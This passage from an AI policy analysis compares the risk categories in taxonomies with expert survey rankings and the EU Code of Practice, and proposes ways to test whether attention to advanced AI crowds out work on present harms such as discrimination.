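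Risto Uuk and colleagues found a similarly wide range of risks in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), which sorts the risks in 86 papers into 13 categories, including loss of control, discrimination, fundamental rights, the environment and concentrated power. More than half of these categories have no clear counterpart among the Code of Practice's four compulsory risks, so the compulsory list covers only part of what researchers have identified.

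These counts don't measure priority. A classification that covers discrimination is counted once, whether it gives the topic a line or a chapter. Compilers often copy categories from one another, and broad categories collect more mentions than narrow ones.

The risks that most worry experts can differ from those that appear most often in the repository. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 risks worried them most for 2025–2030. The 24 risks were similar to the repository's narrower categories. If the experts had chosen at random, about 12.5% would have picked each risk. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by concentrated power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). The loss of a shared sense of reality tied for fourth with 21.6%, although it is one of the rarest categories in the repository. Discrimination, one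 of the most common categories, was not in the top five.

Even this measure depends on the question asked. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when the experts chose their main concerns, but 20th when specialists rated how severe each risk is. A drafter could honestly cite either ranking, and the two would support different lists of risks.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Researchers could test the distraction claim by comparing successive versions of documents in two similar groups, one that added advanced AI between versions and one that did not. Two people would independently label each provision with the risk it addresses and its level on the four-level scale, from a mention to an operative provision.

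Suppose that documents in both groups started with an average of ten operative provisions on present harms. After revision, those that added advanced AI average 12, and the others average 15. Both groups gained provisions on present harms, but the documents that added advanced AI gained three fewer, which would support the distraction claim. If both groups had reached 15, the result would count against the claim. The same comparison would test the opposite worry by showing whether documents that don't mention advanced AI ever acquire duties on loss of control or mass misuse in some other way.

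Budgets would be a stronger test because money spent on one project is not available for another. Researchers could track what governments and foundations spend on discrimination, privacy and labour harms for several years before and after those funders set up a programme on advanced AI. They should compare amounts as well as shares, because the share spent on these harms can fall even when the amount does not. They would also need to decide in advance where to count work that addresses both these harms and advanced AI, such as incident reporting.

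It is hard to tell whether attention to advanced AI changes which risks organisations address, because those that add it will also differ from the others in other ways, and a change of government can alter a budget at the same time, as it may have in Britain. Records of the reasons for each change would help. The Code of Practice drew 427 submissions before drafting began, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. Anyone with access to all of them could check who asked for discrimination to be removed from the main list of risks, and whether they mentioned catastrophic risk, legal scope or the cost of compliance.
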